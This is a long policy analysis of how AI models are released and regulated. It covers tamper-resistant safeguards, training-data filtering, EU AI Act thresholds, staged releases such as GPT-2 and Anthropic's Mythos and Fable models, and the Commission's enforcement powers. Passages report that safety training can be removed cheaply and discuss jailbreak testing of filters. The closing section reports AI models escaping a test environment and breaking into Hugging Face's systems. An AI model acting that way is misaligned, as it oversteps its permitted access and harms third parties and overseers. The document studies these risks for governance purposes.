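A safeguard can survive a download only if it is part of the weights. Researchers have tried many ways of training models to resist harmful changes, and often report that their defences withstand thousands of harmful training examples. The same defences do much worse when other teams attack them. According to Casper and colleagues, the best withstand only a few hundred steps of further training, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

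The more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of the model's training computation for the filtering, but they also removed many harmless documents.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It cut several sets of biology-related training data roughly in half, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's knowledge of biology. Perhaps half was too little, or large models can learn enough from what remains. It's hard to tell which, because developers rarely publish how much they filtered.

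Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science. It does little to prevent toxic language, and it is awkward for computer security, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. It also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that it finds or is given after training. O'Brien's team found that a filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when given a relevant textbook or paper, and many models can now search the web. Another idea, which Tse and colleagues mention, is to keep certain capabilities in separate parts of the model and withhold those parts at release, but researchers have so far shown this only on a small scale.

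Casper and colleagues point out that even a defence that survives thousands of training steps may delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them only tens of dollars. Such a defence might still discourage casual misuse, but once one skilled person publishes an altered model, people without that skill can download it.

### Who answers for a derivative

Under EU law, most people who alter a downloadable model don't become providers themselves, because they use less than a third of the original computation, the indicative threshold in the Commission's guidelines. For the invented model, that threshold is 10^25 operations. By the earlier rule of thumb, a company that continued training all 250 billion weights would reach it after

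10^25 ÷ (6 × 2.5 × 10^11) ≈ 6.7 × 10^12 tokens.

That is 6.7 trillion tokens, a third of the original training data. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens, a substantial job for a small firm, would take only 1.5 × 10^21 operations, one twenty-thousandth of the original computation.

A company may not know how much computation the original model took, since the figure on the EU form goes only to authorities. If the company can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. For the invented model, this would lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10^24, so a company without the figure could become a provider after a third as much training as one that had it.

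Under Recital 109 of the Act, a company that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification, such as any new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, as the invented model does, the company also takes on the safety duties.

One practical argument for a high threshold is that Hugging Face hosts an enormous number of derivatives, many by hobbyists who could not do a provider's paperwork. But computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. Someone who published the result would be far below the threshold. If ten companies modified the invented model one after another, each using 10^24 operations, none would reach the threshold, although their combined computation would be a third of the original's.

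The original developer remains the provider of its own model, but its safety tests don't cover what others make from it. People who publish dangerous derivatives may break other laws, and companies that build derivatives into products have duties under the Act's rules on AI systems. Bengio and colleagues, however, consider it unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

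### Marginal risk and a shrinking gap

A release adds less risk if people can already do the same harm without it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend assessing marginal risk in six steps. The assessor describes the threat and the likely attackers, the risk that exists without open models, and the existing defences. They then consider how much risk open models add and how easily defences could adapt, and state the assessment's assumptions.

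Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six weren't enough to show that open models had increased the risk, though that didn't make them wrong. In their own preliminary analysis, the team found that the marginal risk was considerable for sexual images made without consent, because people could adapt open models to depict particular individuals and run them on ordinary laptops. They found that it was low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024 and needs redoing, because by 2026 Bengio and colleagues had more evidence of AI being used in real cyberattacks.

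The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. Suppose a downloadable model can do exactly what a closed model has been able to do for three months. It adds no new ability, but criminals who download the weights can avoid the closed model's filters, account checks and logs. Those safeguards aren't perfect, so the fair comparison is with what criminals can actually do with the closed model despite them.

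The time between the release of a closed model and that of a downloadable equivalent has become much shorter. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones, while Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. These estimates are based on different tests, so they don't form an exact trend.

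A short gap between closed and open-weight models supports both sides of the argument over open release. A release adds less that is new if similar abilities are already for sale. But when a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer and everyone who might need protection have only a few months to learn from its use before people can download something similar. In cybersecurity the gap is about twice the overall figure, which may be enough time to fix some software but not to replace old equipment in hospitals or power stations. An average across many tests can also hide that a mediocre model is unusually good at something dangerous.

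Each release also raises the baseline for the next. Suppose developers accept any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best downloadable one on a test of dangerous knowledge. If the best model starts at 50, the next can score 53 and the tenth can score 80 without breaking the rule. A fixed limit of 65 would stop the sixth. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem in their own assessment and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. The Code's exemption from securing weaker models has the same weakness.

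### What people gain from open weights

One of the strongest arguments for publishing weights is that outside researchers can then examine a model's internal workings, repeat each other's experiments and check the developer's claims. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

Safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of researchers who ran computer simulations of human behaviour, including toxic speech, and needed a model without safety filters. They also argue that a few companies shouldn't decide alone what a model may say when people increasingly rely on models for information and communication.

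Open weights also save other companies the cost of training. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of chip time to train. At February 2024 cloud prices of $1.80 an hour, that is about $6 million, which a start-up can avoid spending by downloading the models. There is little direct evidence of the wider economic benefit, which Özcan and colleagues infer mainly from studies of open science and open-source software.

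Some of these benefits are smaller than they seem. Researchers can't trace a model's biases to their source without the training data. According to Longpre and colleagues, the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Competition among model developers doesn't reduce the power of the few companies that make AI chips. Open weights also don't guarantee variety. When 69% of new derivatives come from one model family, a flaw in its models can spread to many products.

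Open-weight models also help defenders, because security teams can run them on their own networks and adapt them to their own software. It is uncertain whether this outweighs the help to attackers. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one successful method while defenders have to guard against all of them, and cites an early survey in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term.

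### Where to draw the line

Governments have been reluctant to restrict open weights. According to Toh and Jain, a 2024 US government review found too little evidence to justify restrictions, though it recommended preparing to act if models became more capable. Since then, Chinese developers have taken the lead, and their models account for about 56% of the downloads counted by Lambert and Brand. A country that stopped its own developers from publishing weights would still have to deal with models from elsewhere.

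The popularity of Chinese models has started a separate argument. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' use of these models a security risk. According to The Record, they wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models instead. Running a model locally addresses part of this concern because the data can stay within the company. But the weights could still contain deliberately hidden harmful behaviour, which is difficult to find even with full access.

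Several recent proposals would make openness depend on the model. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. Toh and Jain propose three tiers, administered by regulators or independent bodies. Small models for teaching could be fully open, research models would have more conditions, and the public could not download the weights of frontier models. A model's tier would depend on its capability, autonomy, intended use and safety record, and on how much harm it could do in its field. If these factors placed a model in different tiers, the highest would apply.

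Tse and colleagues would leave more room for publishing frontier models. They work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in releasing them. Under their framework, a model is in the green zone if its risk would remain acceptable even after someone had maliciously modified it, and the developer can then publish the weights. If the model crosses a red line, such as a specified level of ability in biological or cyber attacks, the developer suspends the release. They recommend setting these limits lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because nobody can add a filter or withdraw access once the weights are published. For models in the yellow zone, between these two, developers might give the weights only to vetted researchers, or offer hosted access while they decide whether to publish.

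## Staged release: widening access in steps

A developer can widen access to a model in steps instead of choosing once between keeping it private and opening it to everyone. It can start with a small group and study what happens before giving more people access.

### The parts of a staged release

The developer decides who gets access at each stage and in what form, for example 50 security firms through an API. It also decides what to measure while they use the model, what result would allow the next stage, and whether it could return to the previous stage afterwards. A company might open its API to the public only if outside testers fail to get past its filters in 1,000 hours. If the filters failed later, it could close the API again, but it couldn't take back a model that people had already downloaded.

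A developer that widens access on fixed dates, whatever it finds, still gives other people time to prepare, but it doesn't use what early users reveal.

The hardest part to settle is usually which result permits the next stage. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Developers therefore tend to rely on the absence of reported problems, which is weak evidence of safety unless someone has searched hard for them.

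The European Commission's Code of Practice lists staged release as a possible safeguard in Measure 5.1. Its examples are limiting API access to vetted users, expanding access gradually based on post-market monitoring, and not offering the weights for download at first. Signatories may choose other safeguards, but they must run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, which the Code says could be based on user access. For example, a company could commit to testing again before it admits its 200th customer. If a signatory finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

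### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made the method well known with GPT-2, which wrote fairly convincing English for its time. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published the weights of the smallest version first and a larger version at each later stage.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the published version |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
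| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

From May, selected research partners could also study the two larger versions before OpenAI published them. By November, the largest model's text had scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility in a survey by Cornell researchers, only slightly above the August version's 6.72. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company thought this rate was too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse.

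The small difference in credibility helped justify the last step. The lack of observed misuse was weaker evidence, because OpenAI couldn't see what people did with downloaded copies, and those copies were less capable than the version it was still withholding.

Some machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and objected that outsiders couldn't check its claims without the full model. Others doubted that the delay would achieve much. In August, more than two months before OpenAI's final release stage, two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the largest version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

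### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Critics raised both objections again in 2026, when Anthropic staged the release of a much more capable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April as a model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

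Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that could use it to repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It didn't plan to release the model to the public, but it hoped to offer models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less risky model.

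Eight weeks later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. By the time of the announcement, the first group had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. Glasswing partners could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Fable's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When they detect one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some of the affected requests would be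 harmless.

Most of the evidence for opening the model to the public came from people trying to defeat the filters. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and didn't find one. In another test, Fable refused every harmful single-message request about cyberattacks, even when testers used any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic considered it probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, so it aimed to make them take enough time and resources that they could be caught in time.

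It is harder to tell what result Anthropic required. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet developed the necessary safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it judged its safeguards robust enough for general release. The last tests may have finished in between, but without a threshold set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether a company met its standard or relaxed it.

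Anthropic also released Fable in stages on its subscription plans, including it at no extra cost until 22 June and charging for it separately afterwards. It did this because it didn't know whether it had enough computing capacity, so the dates of those stages aren't evidence about safety.

The hosted stages were reversible. Anthropic suspended both models within days because of US export controls, although government agencies had tested Fable and approved its launch, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic later restored them. Suspending access stops new requests, but it doesn't delete an attack program that a user has already saved.

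Since then the two versions have continued side by side. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, available only to vetted security teams and life scientists. In October, Anthropic divided its programme for security professionals into three tiers of access. The public gets a more restricted version and may never get the other one, although "staged" can suggest that everyone eventually gets what the first users had.

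### Whether the capability claim held up

The case for restricting Mythos Preview depended on the model being unusually good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it (working out how to use it in an attack).

To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had considered the two models about equal, partly because certain tests used an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Glasswing partners received in April.

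The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had given its partners a great deal of free usage with the model, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than older tools. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage might lie more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

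The review supports Anthropic's caution, since attackers need working exploits. It gives less support to the idea that defenders needed this particular model to find flaws in their software. Anthropic could have tested this idea during the first stage by giving some partners the same budget for an older model.

### The November 2026 training delay

A developer can also delay a model before training it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced such a delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei said the delay would last six weeks or more, mainly to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

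Staging limits who may use a finished model, unlike a training delay, which postpones the model's completion. If a developer supplied a finished model only to a few vetted customers, the model could already have a release date on the EU form while most people still had no access to it.

### What one date hides

On 7 April, the first day of Project Glasswing, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, wrote that Anthropic "didn't release" Mythos that day but had made it available to preview partners. On the EU form, however, the release date is the date the model was first released through any distribution channel. Some partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks, so its release date on the form might even be earlier than the announcement.

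Suppose a hospital suffered an unusually sophisticated cyberattack in May. An investigator who knew only the June launch date would rule out Anthropic's new models, although dozens of organisations already had access to Mythos Preview and a criminal could have stolen one of their accounts. An investigator with only the April date might assume that anyone could have used Mythos Preview.

The EU form's entry for distribution methods wouldn't distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because both give black-box access, often through the same API. They differ mainly in their safeguards and permitted users, and a separate entry for each stage would show this. The table shows how much of such an entry could be completed from Anthropic's announcements.

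| Field | First Glasswing group | Second Glasswing group | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Announced 7 April; some partners began weeks earlier | Announced 2 June | 9 June |
| Model | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 |
| Users | About 50 organisations, some named | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | The public |
| Main control on misuse | Choice of partners | Choice of partners; security requirements | Filters; weaker model for risky requests; 30-day data retention |
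| Evidence | Flaws found; hacking tests | Over 10,000 serious flaws found by the first group | Attempts to defeat the filters |
| Condition for general release | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs; no figure | Highly robust safeguards; no figure | Already met, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Reversible? | Yes, for future use | Yes, for future use | Yes, for future use |

A regulator would also need the day the first outside user got access, the exact version, a confidential list of users and their countries, the result the company required, and the name of whoever approved the next stage. Epoch AI's difficulty with the two versions of Mythos Preview shows why the exact version matters. Users' countries matter in the EU because even one European customer in an early stage could bring forward the model's Union market date.

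Each stage can provide different information. While only vetted firms have access, an official can compare the developer's claims with outside tests and learn how long companies take to repair the flaws they find. Expanding access shows whether the vetting still works with more users and more stolen passwords. After general release, logs show how often filters block harmless work and whether people are getting round them. If the developer doesn't report the stages separately, a rise in incidents could mean that the model had become more dangerous or that a thousand times as many people were using it.

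For models with systemic risk, the Code already covers some of this information. In a Model Report, the company describes the versions on the market and how their safeguards differ, explains how it decided to proceed, and lists conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would fail. A material change in how people use the model can also require an update. A move from 200 organisations to the general public would probably qualify, though the Code doesn't specify a number. Adding a row for each stage to the form would therefore mean fairly little extra work for signatories, and an official could see the order of events without reconstructing it from several reports.

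### Early users and the judges of their results

Security firms with a contract to protect are unlikely to behave like the public, and very unlikely to behave like criminals. Their good conduct therefore says little about misuse after a general release. Even if they were typical, a small group could easily miss something rare. If *n* independent sessions pass without a serious incident, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence, at about

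3 ÷ *n*.

After 60,000 sessions without an incident, the incident rate could still be one in 20,000. If the public then started 10 million sessions a week, there could be up to 500 incidents a week.

The best approach is to use early customers to learn things such as how useful the model is and what ordinary faults it has, and to pay other people to attack it. Anthropic did this with Fable. A developer can also add a stage with a few thousand ordinary users before opening the model to millions. These steps reduce the uncertainty, but the first weeks after general release are still partly an experiment, so the developer needs to be ready to reverse the release.

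Another objection is that the developer chooses who tests its model. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who suspected the claims were "overhyped" because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. The AI Security Institute did get access, and its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. This is better evidence than the company's own tests, though most researchers still couldn't repeat the tests.

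The Code goes further. After a model reaches the market, signatories must normally give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators. They may not retaliate against evaluators over unwelcome findings, and ordinarily may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days.

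Even with independent testers, the developer decides what result is good enough and can later change that standard. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its safety controls, as Firstpost reported. If a developer gives a regulator its criteria before a stage begins, the regulator can at least see any later change and ask why.

### Competitors and large firms

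A rival may release a similar model while the careful developer is still testing, as Brown University graduates did to OpenAI in 2019. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Commercial pressure also shortens the wait, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cites it as one influence on how long companies hold models back. The article also reports former OpenAI board member Helen Toner's view that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards.

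A delay can still help after a rival catches up if flaws are repaired in the meantime, because attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw with any model. Anthropic found that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, so the number of flaws repaired would be a better measure of the first stage than the number found. Competitors can also reduce the pressure by staging their own releases. By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

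Early access can also favour companies that are already powerful. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies. This description omits about 40 other organisations in the first group and the 150 that joined in June, but access was still narrow. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 needed them, the first 200 organisations would be 0.1% of that number.

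Starting with large suppliers makes sense for security, since a small clinic benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows even if the clinic never uses the model. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. But a supplier that can use the best model months before its competitors may gain an advantage unrelated to defence. Developers could limit this by allowing early access only for security work and publishing the rules for applicants. A confidential list of users would let a regulator check whether the developer's investors and biggest customers kept getting access first.

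### When the last stage is a download

Developers can also stage an open-weight release. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then broadened access and offered an API, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework, so this account is partly the company's description of its own conduct.

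The last step, publishing the weights, is the only one that nobody can reverse. Tse and colleagues also point out that it exposes a model to every kind of user at once, from people who use ready-made jailbreaks to well-funded teams that can retrain it. An API stage can admit only some of these groups, and its filters can hide what users would do without the filters.

Earlier stages are still useful because the developer can discover a dangerous ability before it releases the weights for download. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a model when the form of release changes. The invented company could use three months of API logs before October to learn which dangerous requests people make and which get past the filters. To decide whether to publish the weights, it would also need a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

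## What a regulator can find out and do after release

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, order its provider to change or withdraw it, and impose fines. It can use these powers only against the model's provider, so they are strongest while the provider still controls the model.

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, regular technical discussions with providers remain the "first tool of choice" for the AI Office, which does this work for the Commission. The office may use the formal powers when those discussions aren't enough.

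### Asking for information

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request a provider's documentation, including the release date and distribution methods, and any other information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. Each request must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The provider of a hosted model can answer many questions, such as how many EU businesses have accounts, how often the filters block requests and when one version replaced another. But it may have no data to send if a cloud company or a customer keeps the logs, and Article 91 gives the Commission no direct way to request information from a company that only resells the model.

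For an open-weight model, a regulator's most useful questions are about the time before release. The developer can hand over its safety tests, the hashes of its files and its reasons for publishing. It can also supply download counts, but not the number of European users. If the developer has no documentation file because of the open-source exemption, the Commission could still ask for evidence that the exemption applies.

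Staged release gives an official the best chance of getting a complete answer about a model's distribution, if the official asks early. When only 50 companies have access, for example, the developer can list them all, with the version each one uses and the date it started. The developer can also state what result it requires before the next stage.

### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the provider's information is insufficient, and may evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

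Officials can test an open-weight model without this power. They can download the files, check the hash and run any tests they like without the developer knowing, including tests on a copy without its safeguards. They need suitable computers, and their results apply only to the files they tested, because a company that hosts the same model may have compressed the weights or added its own filters.

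An official could test a hosted model through an ordinary account, but the host would see every question and might ban the account for probing the model's safeguards. The official needs the host's cooperation to test the model thoroughly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the Commission may demand, including API access, the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model and any access the provider's own employees have. The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

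The Commission may also require the provider to stop logging the tests, as far as this is necessary to keep them confidential. Otherwise the provider could learn the test questions and train the model to answer them. But some safeguards work by finding patterns across many logged requests, which the Commission cannot test while logging is off. It would have to evaluate those safeguards separately and accept that the provider could see the tests.

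A harder problem is making sure that the tested model is the one the public uses, since a host could give officials a version with stricter filters. One check is to send the same questions through the official channel and an ordinary account and compare the results. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the number of questions matters. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of *n* harmful requests that the model refuses on each channel, the standard error of the difference is roughly

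√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *n*].

Suppose the model refuses 95% of requests on the official channel and 90% on the public one. With 100 requests on each channel, the standard error of the gap is 3.7 percentage points, so the five-point gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 on each, the standard error is 1.2 points and the gap is over four times as large, which is strong evidence that the two channels differ. Officials with access to the hosting servers can also calculate the hash of the weights in public use. They need both checks because two services can run identical weights behind different filters.

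In a staged release, officials need to test the version at each stage. A test of Claude Fable 5 wouldn't show what Mythos 5 could do for the vetted security teams that had it. The AI Office had trouble getting such access before its powers took effect. The IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told lawmakers that discussions with Anthropic had not produced access to Mythos. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

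Staffing limits how much of this the AI Office can do. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can appoint independent experts, but it has to consider any contracts they have had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

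### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Article 93 lets the Commission request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a provider meet its ordinary duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Oddly, the Commission can request a risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but the article sets no such condition for a recall.

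The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available, and recall means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. For a hosted model, the two have much the same effect, because the host can block EU accounts within hours and nobody is left with a working copy.

To withdraw an open-weight model, a developer can delete its own files and ask websites and hosting companies to remove theirs, but it can't recall the copies on other people's machines. If the Commission ordered a full recall and then fined the developer for failing to carry it out, the fine would be hard to defend before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or change it. A more realistic order would require steps the developer can take, such as publishing a warning, releasing a corrected version and notifying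 the companies it knows are using the old one.

The Commission therefore has the most influence over an open-weight model before anyone can download it. If the matter is urgent and there appears to be an infringement, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before opening formal proceedings. That is much faster than a fine, since a provider gets at least 21 days just to reply to the preliminary findings. But the Commission needs to know about the release in advance. Notification of a model with systemic risk can give it several months' warning, whereas the Model Report may not arrive until release day or even later. A short delay matters little for an API that the company can close again, but for a download it could mean that the AI Office reads the safety case after the files have spread.

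The Commission may also accept a provider's own commitments to reduce a systemic risk and make them legally binding. For example, a company planning a staged release could commit to not publishing the weights until a new evaluation was complete.

### Fines

The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A small laboratory that gives its weights away and has a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €15 million, more than seven times its turnover, although fines must be proportionate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum for withholding information or access, but *Article 101* sets the same maximum for every breach.

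Fines are one of the few powers that still work after an open-weight release, because they don't depend on getting the model back. A regulator can fine a developer for skipping a required risk assessment or giving misleading answers. Collecting the money may be difficult if the developer has no office, customers or assets in Europe, which is more likely for a company that only publishes files than for one that sells subscriptions there.

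### The first four months

The first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mätzler describes how providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions on their safety duties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that these questions covered security against theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring of how people use a model after release.

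The Commission didn't name the recipients. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies that weren't already in informal talks with the AI Office, so a company that received no formal request could still have been under suspicion. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had been involved in the best-known incidents, were in such talks.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission wouldn't disclose which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. The AI Office could find this out from the documentation form, but the public couldn't. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their incidents. An open letter that month urged EU leaders to follow the requests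 with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. It also called for the EU to check companies' claims about things like computing power instead of relying on their declarations.

The AI Office has opened three channels for reporting breaches, so it doesn't have to find every one itself. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* compares the channels' rules.

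| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | Breaches of the rules for model providers | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Harmful practices and other violations | Yes |
| General complaints | Anyone | Certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |

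According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the general complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about a provider's duties under Articles 53 to 55. An independent researcher who finds that a widely downloaded model is dangerous therefore has no obvious form for reporting it. The researcher could try to interest the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk.

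The distribution method also affects who is willing to complain. A downstream complaint includes the complainant's name, and the provider under investigation can get access to the file. A company that depends on the provider's API may worry about losing access, but one that runs downloaded weights can keep its product running even if it upsets the developer. Employees may be the best source for open-weight releases because much of the important evidence, such as a failed test that managers ignored, predates publication.

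### When a developer has to report an incident

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice gives signatories a fixed deadline for the first report, depending on the harm.

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
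| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit for the first report starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. After the first report, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

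Suppose that on 1 December 2027 hackers use the invented company's model to wreck equipment at a power station. If they used the API, the company might find the attack in its logs on 3 December, and its first report would be due by 5 December. If they used a downloaded copy, the company might learn of the attack only when police found the model's files on a suspect's computer in March 2028, and the two-day reporting period would begin then. If nobody ever identified the model, the period would never begin, and the AI Office would have no report and no breach to punish.

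Early in a staged release, the developer has fewer accounts to search and can require participants by contract to report problems immediately. The reporting requirement works well for accidents and stolen passwords, but a participant that is misusing the model is unlikely to report itself.

The Code expects signatories to look for incidents in sources such as news reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report them. An open-weight developer depends on these sources much more than a developer that hosts its own model.

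### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

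Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that, according to the officials, both companies had informed them privately before going public. Anthropic had just disclosed similar break-ins during its own tests. Benifei may not have known about those conversations. The officials are better placed to know what the Commission was told, but they didn't give dates. Their account would be true even if OpenAI had told them only an hour before publishing its blog post, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI did so within five days of realising what its models had done.

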